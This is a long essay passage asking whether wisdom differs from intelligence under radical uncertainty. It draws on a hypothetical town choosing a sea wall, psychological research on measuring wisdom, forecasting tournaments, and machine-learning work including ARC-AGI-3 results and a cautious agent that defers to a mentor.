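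The second kind is a transformative choice, which changes what the person who makes it cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. People cannot fully know beforehand what parenthood will be like, and it may change their priorities. Moving inland could change what the town's residents value in a similar way. Suppose a wall would cost 60 million and moving 50 million, and residents today would value the harbour they'd lose at 20 million. Moving would then cost 70 million, so they should build the wall. But if they would value the harbour at only 5 million twenty years after moving, the cost by that later valuation is 55 million, and they should move.

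The calculation is easy once someone decides whose values to use. Averaging the two sets gives 62.5 million for the move, which narrowly favors the wall, but the town would still have to choose to weight them equally, and to count future values at all when the residents would acquire them only by moving. More intelligence would help the town predict how its residents will change, but it is much less clear that it would show whether the council should serve their present or future values.

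### Two mayors

In all these cases, the decision-makers may lack knowledge or have objectives that aren't fully settled. A fairer test of whether wisdom is something separate would hold knowledge and objectives fixed.

Imagine two identical towns whose mayors, Ana and Bea, have the same evidence about the sea, the same computers, and the same aim of keeping costs down. Both accept the harbour engineer's probabilities, under which the low wall has an expected cost of 44 million and the staged wall 47 million. Ana builds the low wall, but Bea builds the staged one because she wants to be able to raise it if the table is wrong in a way nobody has listed.

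Many people would call Bea the wiser of the two, but it is hard to explain why. Perhaps the mayors disagree about the odds. If Bea thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance of an unlisted threat, and that the staged wall would then cost 57 million less than the low one, her choice has the better expected value. If the evidence supports Bea's view, she has drawn a better conclusion from it, and her wisdom is just more knowledge. If it supports both views equally, she is no wiser than Ana.

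Or perhaps the mayors agree about everything, including the chance of a surprise and what it would do to each wall. Then Bea expects to spend an extra 3 million for nothing she values. Her choice looks arbitrary, and might be no better than a habit of always buying the second-cheapest option. If the surprise is rain trapped behind the wall, the staged wall will also cost 50 million more than the low one, because its foundations allow the town to raise the wall but do not help water drain.

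This dilemma is a serious problem for the idea that wisdom is a separate relation to ignorance. It assumes that an agent's beliefs and values settle what the agent should do, which someone who accepts one of the rules for sets of priors would deny. Two mayors could share the whole range of opinion between the engineer and the climatologist, yet only one might choose by the worst-case expectation, which favours the staged wall. But that only moves the question to the choice of rule. If wisdom is separate, Ana and Bea must differ in some other way, most likely in skill, attitude or character.

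### Skill, attitude and character

Bea might have a skill that Ana lacks even if they agree on every fact, just as two people can agree on every fact about bicycles when only one of them can ride. The mayors' equal computing power doesn't rule this out, since two identical computers need not play chess equally well. The newer encyclopedia entry describes several theories that treat wisdom as a skill. The philosopher Jason Swartwood, for example, compares practical wisdom to the expertise of a firefighter, who combines quick intuition with deliberation.

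Bea's choice would not be arbitrary if it came from a skill that led to better results. Suppose a thousand pairs of towns faced this decision, and in 80 of them an unlisted threat made the staged wall 57 million cheaper. Mayors like Bea would save 80 × 57 = 4,560 million in those towns and lose 920 × 3 = 2,760 million in the others, a gain of 1.8 million per town. If only 30 had such a threat, these mayors would lose 1.2 million per town. Bea's habit could therefore be good even if she could not say how often such threats occur.

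But it matters how Bea acquired the habit. If she learned it from surprises that Ana never experienced, the two did not have the same evidence after all. If they had the same experiences and only Bea learned from them, she is the better learner, which on most views makes her more intelligent. If she did not learn the habit from anything, she was lucky, and Aristotle would not count that as wisdom, since he held that someone who reaches the right act by a false argument has not deliberated well. Some philosophers also think that know-how is a form of factual knowledge, which would put skill back on the first side of the dilemma.

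Matt Stichter, who defends a skill theory, has discussed a further worry about morality. People develop skills through feedback, but it is hard to find out whether one has acted rightly. Feedback is also scarce for decisions about sea walls. A firefighter may learn within minutes whether a decision worked, whereas a mayor may build one wall in her life and retire before finding out whether it holds.

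Attitude is a more promising answer. Ana and Bea would both put the probability of severe seas at 10 per cent, but Ana treats the engineer's table as a description of the sea, while Bea treats it as the best guess available. So Ana closes the file, while Bea asks a drainage engineer to walk the site, invites objections from residents, and sets a date to review the decision. Two people with the same beliefs today may therefore have different ones next year, because one of them kept investigating. Whitcomb's depressed sage lacks a desire for the good life, but nothing in the story suggests that he would stop questioning a doubtful table, so he does not count against this answer.

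An optimiser could copy Bea's behaviour. A site visit is cheap and might prevent a disaster, so it has a good expected value under many priors. But to calculate that value, the optimiser needs some estimate of what the visit might find, and Bea asked for the visit without one. This is the best reason for thinking that her attitude adds something to her beliefs. The attitude still needs justification, because someone who never stopped investigating would never build a wall, and Bea has to judge when to stop.

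Character could explain why Bea acts on her doubts even though the builder wants the contract, the officials want to look certain, and the meeting has run late. Ana may have noticed the same weakness in the table and said nothing. According to the newer entry, Socrates needed courage as well as humility, since he questioned powerful people and kept doing so when it put his life at risk. In real institutions, character may be the most important of the three differences. But courage is useful to Bea because she, like Ana, has something to fear. An agent with no career, vanity or impatience could get the same result without it. A cautious character also isn't always a wise one, since a timid mayor would build the staged wall too, but would build it in every town and at any price.

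### Deciding how to decide

A defender of the optimiser can argue that Bea's judgement about when to stop looking is another calculation. Thinking takes time and money but sometimes improves a decision, so a sensible agent should keep thinking for as long as the expected improvement outweighs the time and money it takes. Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their version of this idea resource-rational analysis. They explain human thinking as a good use of limited time and brainpower, in which a shortcut can be the best strategy once the time and effort it saves are counted.

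The town can apply the idea to a proposed study that would show for certain which adviser is right. The two are equally likely to be right, and the council, having averaged their opinions, plans to build the staged wall. If the study shows that the climatologist is right, the council will build the staged wall anyway and save nothing. If it shows that the engineer is right, the council will switch to the low wall and save 3 million. The study is therefore worth half of 3 million, or 1.5 million, so the council should commission it for 1 million but not for 2 million.

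All the metacognitive tasks that Johnson and colleagues describe could fit this pattern. Daphne's conversation with her colleague takes a few minutes and may save a patient, so it is well worth having. Ron should check his facts when an error in them would probably change his plan. If this is right, metacognition is optimising applied to thinking, rather than an alternative to optimising.

This reply is powerful, and it may be correct for familiar problems, but it leads to a regress. Working out that the study is worth 1.5 million also cost the council something. To find out whether that calculation was worthwhile, the council would need a second one, and then a third to justify the second. The total cost need not be large. If the study costs 1 million and each further level of thought costs a tenth as much as the one before, even an endless series would cost only about 1.11 million. But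 no agent can complete an endless series, so at some level it has to use a method that it has not evaluated.

A defender can answer that the agent need not evaluate the method. Evolution, training or long practice may have given it a good rule for when to stop thinking, just as an outfielder can catch a ball without doing geometry. Resource-rational analysis describes what makes the rule good, and the agent only has to follow the rule. This resembles Thorstad's distinction between what makes an act right and how people should decide, and it stops the regress. But it works because evolution, training or practice has tested the rule on many similar problems, and when a problem is unlike any earlier one, none of them has selected the rule for it.

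The calculation of the study's value also leaves out the most valuable thing the study might do, which is to discover something nobody had considered. It includes only two possible findings, that the engineer is right or that the climatologist is. If the researchers happened to notice the rainwater collecting behind the wall, their work could be worth far more than 1.5 million, but the council could not include that benefit without already having thought of the rainwater. The council could use records of how often earlier studies found something unexpected, which would work as well as the climatologist's column for "something else" and have the same limits.

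The regress is a problem for the psychologists too. Daphne needs a way to tell when humility is appropriate, because a surgeon who doubts herself halfway through an operation may do more harm than one who carries on. If she uses a further strategy to decide when to be humble, she needs a way to tell when to trust that strategy. Neither theory can have agents choose every method they use.

Aristotle thought reasoning about action has to end in something like perception. He wrote that people should listen to the unproved opinions of the old and experienced, because experience has "given them an eye". A harbour pilot may develop such an eye over thousands of arrivals, since he learns within the hour each time whether he judged the current correctly. A mayor who will build only one sea wall has to rely on judgement trained on other decisions, without knowing how much they resemble this one.

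## Whether wisdom and intelligence come apart in people

If wisdom is just intelligence applied to difficult problems, people who do well on intelligence tests should usually be wise too. Psychologists have been able to check this with formal tests of wisdom since 1990, but they disagree about what such a test should contain, and the answer depends partly on which test they use.

### How psychologists score wisdom

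The oldest method of measuring wisdom comes from Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. An interviewer describes a difficult situation, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and asks the participant to think aloud about what one could consider and do. Trained raters then score the answer on five criteria (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023, *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*). These are knowledge of facts about human life, knowledge of ways to deal with its problems, attention to the circumstances people live in, tolerance of different values, and the recognition and management of uncertainty. A participant who says only that 15 is too young would score badly, while one who asks whether the girl is seriously ill, or lives where early marriage is normal, would do better.

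Questionnaires are easier to administer. People say how far they agree with statements about themselves, such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life". But a wise person who knows her faults may rate herself lower than a foolish person would rate himself. Some questionnaires therefore include statements that foolish people are likely to endorse, such as that ignorance is bliss, but Dong and colleagues note that people who like to present themselves well still tend to score higher.

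The psychologist Igor Grossmann developed a third method, which scores what he calls wise reasoning. Participants read about a conflict between people or groups and describe how they think it will unfold. Raters check whether the answer covers six things: other people's perspectives, the likelihood of change, more than one possible outcome, compromise, the limits of one's own knowledge, and a way to resolve the conflict. In a related questionnaire, people recall a real quarrel with a friend and answer 21 questions about how they thought at the time.

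People who score as wise by one of these methods often don't by another. According to Dong and colleagues, scores on different wisdom tests usually correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect agreement. Tests of a single quality should correlate much more strongly.

### Wisdom scores and intelligence scores

Psychologists commonly divide intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems such as completing a pattern, and crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. In *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis at York University in Toronto, Darboh (2023) pooled earlier studies that measured wisdom and either kind of intelligence. The results below are Darboh's figures converted into correlations.

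| Type of intelligence | Studies | Correlation with wisdom | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystallised | 14 | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Fluid | 10 | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.22 |

These are weak relationships. With a correlation of 0.18, the person with the larger vocabulary in a randomly chosen pair would have the higher wisdom score about 56 per cent of the time. *How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development* puts the general correlation between the two fields' measures higher, at about 0.3, which would raise the figure to 60 per cent. *Wisdom and fluid intelligence are dissociable in healthy older adults* reports that fluid intelligence leaves more than 95 per cent of the variation in wisdom unexplained. This is consistent with Darboh's result, since any correlation below about 0.22 leaves that much unexplained.

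Some of the unexplained variation must be error, because an unreliable test correlates weakly with everything. Suppose two wisdom tests correlate at only 0.3 because each measures the same quality poorly, while a vocabulary test has a reliability of 0.9. The standard correction divides the observed correlation between vocabulary and wisdom by the square root of 0.3 × 0.9, which raises it from 0.18 to about 0.35. Vocabulary would then account for 12 per cent of the differences in wisdom instead of 3. Better tests might therefore show a considerably stronger link, but wisdom and intelligence would still be far from identical.

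But the tests may not measure the same quality. Judith Glück and colleagues gave four of them to the same people, along with tests of reasoning and vocabulary and a questionnaire on the personality trait of openness to experience. The table shows some of the correlations from their paper, *How to measure wisdom*.

| Wisdom test | Inductive reasoning | Vocabulary | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin tasks | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
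| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

On one questionnaire, people who reasoned better scored slightly lower on wisdom. All four tests correlated much more strongly with openness than with either kind of intelligence. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, by Glück and Nic Weststrate, offers a simple explanation for such differences. Wisdom tests that focus on thinking correlate more with intelligence, and tests that focus on other qualities correlate more with values or well-being. The measured gap between wisdom and intelligence therefore depends partly on how researchers design the test.

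If intelligence means finding actions that score well across many settings, intelligence tests also measure only part of it. A vocabulary question or a pattern puzzle has a right answer, and the test-taker doesn't have to ask whether it is the right question. Consulting other people and expecting circumstances to change would help an optimiser in many settings, yet these habits raise scores on wisdom tests and mostly don't affect scores on intelligence tests. A defender of the optimiser can therefore accept all the low correlations and attribute them to what intelligence tests leave out.

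In one of the studies in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, older people did worse on tests of fluid ability but not on tests of crystallised ability. If wisdom were mainly fluid intelligence, it should decline through adulthood. Darboh pooled 52 studies and found that wisdom increased very slightly with age, although the average relationship was negative in samples made up only of older people. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Dong and colleagues similarly reported almost no gain with age overall and a decline in old age, perhaps because cognitive abilities decline. So wisdom does not simply follow fluid intelligence, but the scores only weakly support Aristotle's advice to defer to the old.

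### What wisdom scores predict

If wisdom scores predict something that intelligence scores do not, the difference between the two sets of scores cannot be only random test error, because random error doesn't predict anything.

In *A route to well-being* (2013), Grossmann and four colleagues scored how wisely a random sample of Americans reasoned about social conflicts. People with higher scores were more satisfied with life, had better relationships, brooded less and lived longer. Wise reasoning was still related to well-being after the researchers controlled for income and similar factors, verbal ability and several personality traits. Intelligence had no relationship with well-being.

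This is better evidence of a real difference than any low correlation, but well-being is an odd measure of good decisions. A mayor can be content and well liked and still misjudge the risk from the sea. It is also unclear which causes which, since good health and a happy marriage may make it easier to be reasonable about a quarrel. The result doesn't hold for every wisdom test, either. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes an interview that asks people about their strengths and weaknesses as a friend, to measure insight into their own lives. Its creators found no correlation between those scores and well-being.

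Wisdom and intelligence also differ in how they relate to education. In the study of social class, people who had not attended college scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on crystallised ability than people with postgraduate degrees, and 0.75 lower on fluid ability. Yet people with less education reasoned more wisely about personal conflicts than more educated people with similar test scores. The researchers suggest that this is because working-class life depends more on getting along with others. The comparison relies heavily on statistical adjustment because education and test scores are so closely linked. Higher crystallised ability was also associated with wiser reasoning. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if tests of wisdom and intelligence measure the same ability.

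### One trait or several habits

Most of this research gives each person a single wisdom score, which assumes that all the answers reflect one fairly stable quality. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom Reconsidered*, tested this assumption by following 499 North American adults for a year. At several points, participants recalled a bad experience and rated how far they had used four features of wise thinking: intellectual humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, consideration of other perspectives, and a search for compromise.

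Smith and colleagues compared two explanations of why these features tend to occur together. One is that an underlying trait produces them all, just as one infection produces both a fever and a cough. The other is that the features form a network in which they affect one another directly. For example, someone who considers a neighbour's view of a dispute may become less sure of her own, and then more willing to compromise. The network model fitted the answers better.

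The features also varied from one situation to another, and were less stable over the year than personality or well-being. Patterns within one person over time differed from patterns between people. In the same way, fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any given typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. So even if humble people compromise more than others, a person may not compromise more on days when she feels humble.

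If this is right, it makes little sense to ask whether wisdom in general correlates with intelligence. A mayor might admit the limits of what she knows about the sea but be stubborn about her budget, and a single wisdom score would not show the difference. The evidence is limited, though, because participants rated their own thinking about past bad experiences, and they may remember being more open-minded than they were.

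Other research supports the idea that wise reasoning depends on the occasion. In *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016) found that it varied substantially within the same person, and that people reasoned more wisely about problems involving other people than about problems that did not. That is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these scores to a decision about a sea wall.

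People also tend to reason more wisely about other people's conflicts than about their own, a pattern psychologists call Solomon's paradox. Alex Huynh and colleagues explain that in a personal conflict people become absorbed in their own perspective and more certain that it is correct. A person's vocabulary stays the same when the conflict is her own, so intelligence alone cannot explain the difference. An optimiser's defender can reply that a clever person also solves fewer puzzles when she is tired or upset. On that view, a quarrel temporarily interferes with intelligence, and wisdom is intelligence working without interference. The reply is plausible, but if it is right, something besides ability still determines how well people use their ability.

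### Diaries in the third person

*Solomon's Paradox*, a note from the Wisdom & Culture Lab, which studied the effect, reports that people reason as wisely about themselves as about others if they view their own situation from a distance. Grossmann, Anna Dorfman and colleagues turned this into a training method and tested it in *Training for Wisdom* (2021).

Their two experiments involved 555 adults. In the first, participants wrote every day for a month about that day's most significant experience, some in the first person and others in the third. A woman called Maria who was writing in the third person might ask "Why did Maria feel insulted?" instead of "Why did I feel insulted?" Before and after the month, the researchers assessed how wisely participants reasoned about difficult encounters with other people. Those who wrote in the third person improved. The second experiment lasted a week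 and added a group with no instructions about pronouns. Writing in the third person again led to wiser reasoning than either alternative.

Because the researchers assigned people to the groups, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. It also bears on whether wisdom can change separately from intelligence, since a month of diary entries is unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent. In the year-long study, too, people who reported more distance from their own experience than usual, along with more distress, reported more of the four features three months later.

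It is less clear whether the diaries made people better at handling conflict or only taught them to describe conflicts in a way that scores well. Nobody checked how the quarrels ended. Lee, Bangen and colleagues (2020), in *Outcomes of Randomized Clinical Trials of Interventions*, reviewed a larger group of trials and reported benefits, though there were signs that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. But those trials aimed to improve kindness, control of emotions and spirituality, none of which would obviously help a council notice that its list of dangers is too short.

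### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments record who turned out to be right, which research on wisdom mostly does not. In 2011 the research agency of the American intelligence services began a competition in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of political events. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead the most successful team, the Good Judgment Project.

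They used the Brier score, which in its simplest form squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event occurs, someone who gave it 80 per cent gets (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 30 per cent gets 0.49. Over many questions, forecasters do best by stating exactly what they believe, so they gain nothing by sounding humble or confident.

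In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues studied more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. Accuracy correlated at roughly 0.2 with scores on a test of fluid reasoning, and at roughly 0.1 with scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, which asks, for instance, whether people should take account of evidence against their beliefs. Political knowledge predicted accuracy about as well as reasoning did. The participants were more intelligent than average, and their narrower range of intelligence probably weakened its correlation with accuracy.

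So intelligence was the better predictor of the two, which favours the optimiser, though neither explained much. How often people updated their forecasts was a better predictor, with a correlation with accuracy of about 0.5. This is partly because news keeps arriving, so someone who returns to a question in its last week knows more than someone who answered it once and left. But returning to a question is also a habit, and people who start with identical information can differ in it. Bea, the mayor who treated the engineer's table as a best guess and kept investigating, differed from Ana in the same way.

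The tournament also provided a direct test of whether political probabilities mean anything. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser, working with Mellers, Tetlock and Joshua Baker, rounded 888,328 forecasts. They divided the probability scale into a few ranges, like those that intelligence analysts express with words such as "likely", and replaced each forecast with a single value for its range. This consistently reduced accuracy, so the finer distinctions were meaningful.

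Precision matters most for forecasts close to certainty. If events that a forecaster rates at 55 per cent happen 55 per cent of the time, rounding those forecasts to 50 worsens her average Brier score by 1 per cent, from 0.2475 to 0.25. If she is equally reliable at 99 per cent, rounding to 93 worsens it by 36 per cent, from 0.0099 to 0.0135. Consistent with this, the best forecasters in the tournament lost the most from rounding, but Friedman and his colleagues found that the loss did not depend only on extreme forecasts or on short-term questions.

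Hundreds of volunteers gave probabilities with no frequencies to rely on, and even fairly small differences between those probabilities were informative. This is the best evidence against the claim that numbers are useless in politics. Keynes called it a polite pretence to calculate with probabilities that nobody knows, and Kay suspects that such probabilities disguise uncertainty. But on questions like the ones the volunteers answered, Friedman and Zeckhauser were right to want a number from each of Obama's advisers.

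However, the organisers had to be able to score every question, so each came with a list of possible answers and a date, usually within a year, by which one of them would prove correct. The organisers could have asked whether bin Laden was in the compound, but not whether Obama should send in the SEALs. Forecasters did not have to choose what to do or decide what mattered, and every question was about something its author had already imagined. The tournaments therefore show that people can do much better under ambiguity than Keynes's remarks suggest, but they do not test how people do under radical uncertainty.

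### Scores that reward humility

Wisdom tests have nearly the opposite fault. Their problems are open-ended, like most of those a council faces, but the scores seldom depend on outcomes. Raters judge an answer by how the person reasons, and their criteria include humility. In the Berlin tasks, raters give credit for recognising uncertainty. *Wisdom, bias, and balance*, the paper behind the questionnaire about a real quarrel, lists intellectual humility first among its examples of wise thought. A finding that people with high wisdom scores recognise the limits of their knowledge therefore mostly reflects how the tests are scored.

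Suppose two residents write to the council about the sea wall. The first considers the views of fishermen, builders and taxpayers, points out that the climate may change, admits that nobody can be sure, and suggests the staged wall as a compromise. The second writes, "Put gates in the low wall or the rain will drown us." The first letter would score far higher under Grossmann's six headings, but if rain later collects behind the wall, following the second letter's advice would have saved the town.

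The two letters do not prove that the criteria are wrong. A good way of reasoning can still fail on a particular occasion, and considering many perspectives might help people find overlooked dangers more often than bluntness does. But the scores are based on the assumption that it does, and they do not test this against results.

Wisdom researchers know about many of these problems. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the field relies too much on questionnaires that ignore context and so cannot establish whether a strategy such as humility suits the situation, and researchers are only beginning to study when features of wisdom do harm. In their systematic review *Wisdom in time*, Grossmann, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that many conclusions about how wisdom develops or what it leads to come from studies that did not follow people over time.

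*Navigating the unknown*, a recent review of the field, shows how psychologists have moved from trying to describe rare wise individuals to looking for processes that help people judge well under uncertainty. It proposes that people draw possible strategies from proverbs, stories and admired examples, and use metacognition to choose the one that suits the occasion. It connects the processes involved in wisdom with emotional balance, good relationships, cooperation and less political polarisation. These results are valuable, and cooperation at least involves more than how people describe their thoughts. But someone could achieve all four and still make a bad practical decision, such as building the wrong wall. The main evidence that wisdom improves judgement under uncertainty therefore comes from social life, where the uncertainty is largely about other people.

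### Judging by results

The effect of good judgement on results is hard to study because luck obscures it. With the earlier figures, in which an unlisted threat strikes 80 towns in every thousand, mayors like Bea do better than mayors like Ana by an average of 1.8 million per town. But most mayors like Bea will appear to have wasted 3 million on the staged wall, and a few will appear brilliant. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling Bea's advantage from luck, researchers would need to compare about 640 pairs of towns and wait decades to see what happens to the sea level.

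A computer game would be quicker. Each player would govern a long series of imaginary towns, with a budget, advisers and a list of known dangers. In some towns, the designers would include a danger that was not on the list, such as trapped rain, and leave clues that a player could investigate at a cost. In the rest, the list would be complete, so a player who took expensive precautions everywhere would lose money. Researchers would first measure intelligence, relevant knowledge and wise reasoning, then score players only by what happened to their towns.

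If wisdom adds something to intelligence, then among players of equal intelligence and knowledge, those with higher wisdom scores should do better across the whole series, mainly because they do better in the towns with hidden dangers. The study would need about 800 players to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. The researchers could also ask a random half of the players to keep a third-person diary for a month before playing. If the diaries raised wisdom scores but did not improve results in the towns, that would suggest they had only trained people to sound wise.

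The study depends on players meeting dangers they have not thought of, even though the designers would have thought of them all. The players' unawareness would not last long, because anyone who has lost one town to a danger that was not on the list will start looking for the next. The first hidden danger each player meets would therefore be the most informative.

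## What machines show about optimisation and the unforeseen

Nobody seems to have tried the game of imaginary towns on people, but AI researchers have tested machines on games with hidden rules. Machines are useful here because they are explicitly optimisers: their designers write down an objective and train them to score well on it. Their ability has also risen quickly, so we can check whether their trouble with the unforeseen shrinks as they improve. If it does, the trouble was probably due to a lack of intelligence.

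### Evolution and the fixed world

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that this blindspot will not shrink by itself. They mainly criticise reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. They think its mathematics leaves out what Knight called uncertainty, and that biological evolution copes with such uncertainty much better. In the late 1980s, for example, zebra mussels crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and outcompeted native species in waters their ancestors had never encountered.

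Lehman and colleagues describe two strategies for an unpredictable world. Under "anticipate-and-train", designers collect problems, add whatever variations they can think of, train one system on them all and release it. Under "diversify-and-filter", many different designs compete, the world eliminates those that fail, and the survivors keep varying. Most machine learning follows anticipate-and-train, while evolution, markets and science mostly follow diversify-and-filter.

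They blame several assumptions for the weakness of reinforcement learning. It usually assumes that the agent will work in the same world it trained in, and that this world will not change. It also discounts the future. The agent maximises the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1. If a step is a year and γ is 0.95, a flood that costs the town 200 million in eighty years' time counts as only about 3 million today.

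Training also usually consists of separate episodes, so a robot can wear out its motors to finish each task slightly faster without the damage lowering its score in later tasks. Because the agent maximises an average, it rates a taxi that takes 40 minutes, give or take 5, no higher than one that takes 40 minutes, give or take 20. Lehman and colleagues add that companies often release many copies of one trained system, so a rare kind of weather could make hundreds of self-driving cars fail on the same day.

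A defender of the optimiser can say that most of these are faults in the objective. A designer can penalise the robot for wear to protect its motors, or raise γ to give the next century more weight. Lehman and colleagues know that researchers make such repairs, but reply that nearly every repair requires someone to specify in advance how the world might vary. Even "learning to learn", in which a program trains on many tasks so that it can adapt to new ones, usually draws all the tasks from a collection that the researcher chose. The program then does best by working out which familiar kind of task it faces, and need not learn how to handle an unfamiliar kind.

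This reply is the strongest part of their argument. It also applies to the climatologist's table, because no amount of training on three kinds of sea would have prepared anyone for trapped rain.

They also doubt that a system can simply generalise from what it knows. Suppose a program has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. It will use the same features to classify a species it has never seen, whereas a sensible forager would leave the mushroom alone.

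### Most lineages die out

The comparison makes evolution look more successful than it is. By the usual estimates, more than 99 per cent of the species that have ever lived are extinct. Lehman and colleagues mention the trilobites, which flourished for over 200 million years and then vanished, and they say that evolution eliminates unlucky bets along with bad ones. People notice the zebra mussel because it survived, but few would notice a species that died in the ballast tank. If a thousand towns built flood walls at random and ten were still dry after a century, those ten would look far-sighted even if nobody in them had judged well.

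Life as a whole is robust, but a single lineage usually isn't, and the town is like a single lineage. A national government could use diversify-and-filter by building different walls in different places and copying whichever lasted, but the residents behind the walls that failed would be harmed.

Another of their examples is also weaker than it looks. They point out that people who learned to drive in America manage in Britain, while a self-driving system trained only on American roads probably would not. But the American driver knows before arriving that the British drive on the left, so the change is hardly unforeseen.

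Evolution gives little support to the case for wisdom either, since it has no foresight and makes no judgements. Lehman and colleagues describe it as a search that used enormous computation and very few built-in assumptions. They want machine learning to borrow from it and say that nothing in principle prevents this. If they are right, the remedy for an optimiser that cannot handle surprises may be a different kind of search.

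### Games without instructions

Lehman and colleagues concede that language models cope with a wide range of situations, but argue that something is still missing. As evidence, they cite the ARC puzzles, which people find simple but these models long failed to solve. Each puzzle requires a skill that the training data barely covers, so it is something like an unknown unknown for the model.

The newest version is a better test of the unforeseen, and machines have improved at it very quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long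 as two separate programs combined.

To score each level, the designers divide the human baseline number of moves by the machine's and square the result, so a machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. When the games came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent. In a game with five levels, a model could score that much by finishing only the easiest level in three or four times the human number of moves.

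By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, which let a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reached 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. With that software and the highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The benchmark's designers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

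The claim that people can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it, and the baseline for a level covers only those who completed it. Memory also affects scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining a model's reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's 62.7 per cent did not depend on those settings, so most of the rise since March seems to be a real gain in ability.

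In one test, Astra could also write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. This resembles Hammond's cycle, and Astra did some of the model enrichment itself, which was the one part Hammond did not think could be routine. It is the best evidence here that a stronger optimiser can notice what its model lacks.

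This evidence is limited because the designers fixed the rules and goal of every game. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The standard instructions also state that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win. This implies, before the first move, that there are rules to discover and that some series of moves will succeed. On the scale that Walker and colleagues proposed, the model's position is recognised ignorance of the reducible kind. The climatologist had no warning that there was anything to discover, because her table looked complete.

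Mistakes in the games also do little harm. A wrong move loses a little efficiency, and some games let the player undo it, but a town that builds the wrong wall has to live with it. The player also never has to ask whether winning is worthwhile.

Machines have also made progress in forecasting contests, with a similar limit. When Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues introduced the ForecastBench test in 2024, the best human forecasters still beat every language model tested. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of mostly human entrants. As in the intelligence agencies' tournament, the organisers had already written the questions and decided how to settle them.

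The results are strong evidence against the claim that optimisers fail whenever a task is new, but they do not show that an optimiser can handle radical uncertainty.

### An agent that assumes the worst

A different question is whether an optimiser can be careful about what it does not know. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an ideal agent to avoid kinds of failure that its designers cannot list. Like AIXI, it starts with a prior over many models of the world and updates by Bayes' rule, but it can also hand a decision to a mentor, which might be a person or a program that people already trust.

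Suppose this agent operates the floodgates in the town's harbour. It can stick to the familiar routine or try a new one. The table shows how well each routine would work according to four models of the harbour, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Share of the agent's belief | Familiar routine | New routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 2% | 0.5 | 0 |

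The agent decides as follows.

1. It keeps the most probable models until they cover more than a set share of its belief, called β. If β is 95 per cent, it keeps A, B and C, which cover 98 per cent.
2. It judges each routine by the worst of those models. The familiar routine scores 0.5 and the new one 0.1.
3. It prefers the routine with the better worst case, which is the familiar one. An agent that maximised expected value would try the new routine, which has an average of 0.79.
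4. It considers asking the mentor, who in this case is the harbour master. It picks one model of the harbour and one theory of how the harbour master behaves, both at random but in proportion to their probabilities, and works out how well he would do.
5. It hands over if his result beats its own worst case by more than a random margin. If he would score 0.85 and the margin is equally likely to be anything up to 2, the agent hands over with a probability of 17.5 per cent. It always hands over if its own worst case is zero.

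β determines how cautious the agent is. With β at 85 per cent, the agent would keep only models A and B and try the new routine.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that, with suitable settings, the agent will almost certainly never cause an event that has not happened before, even if the designers did not describe the event in advance. If such an event does happen, the mentor will probably have caused it.

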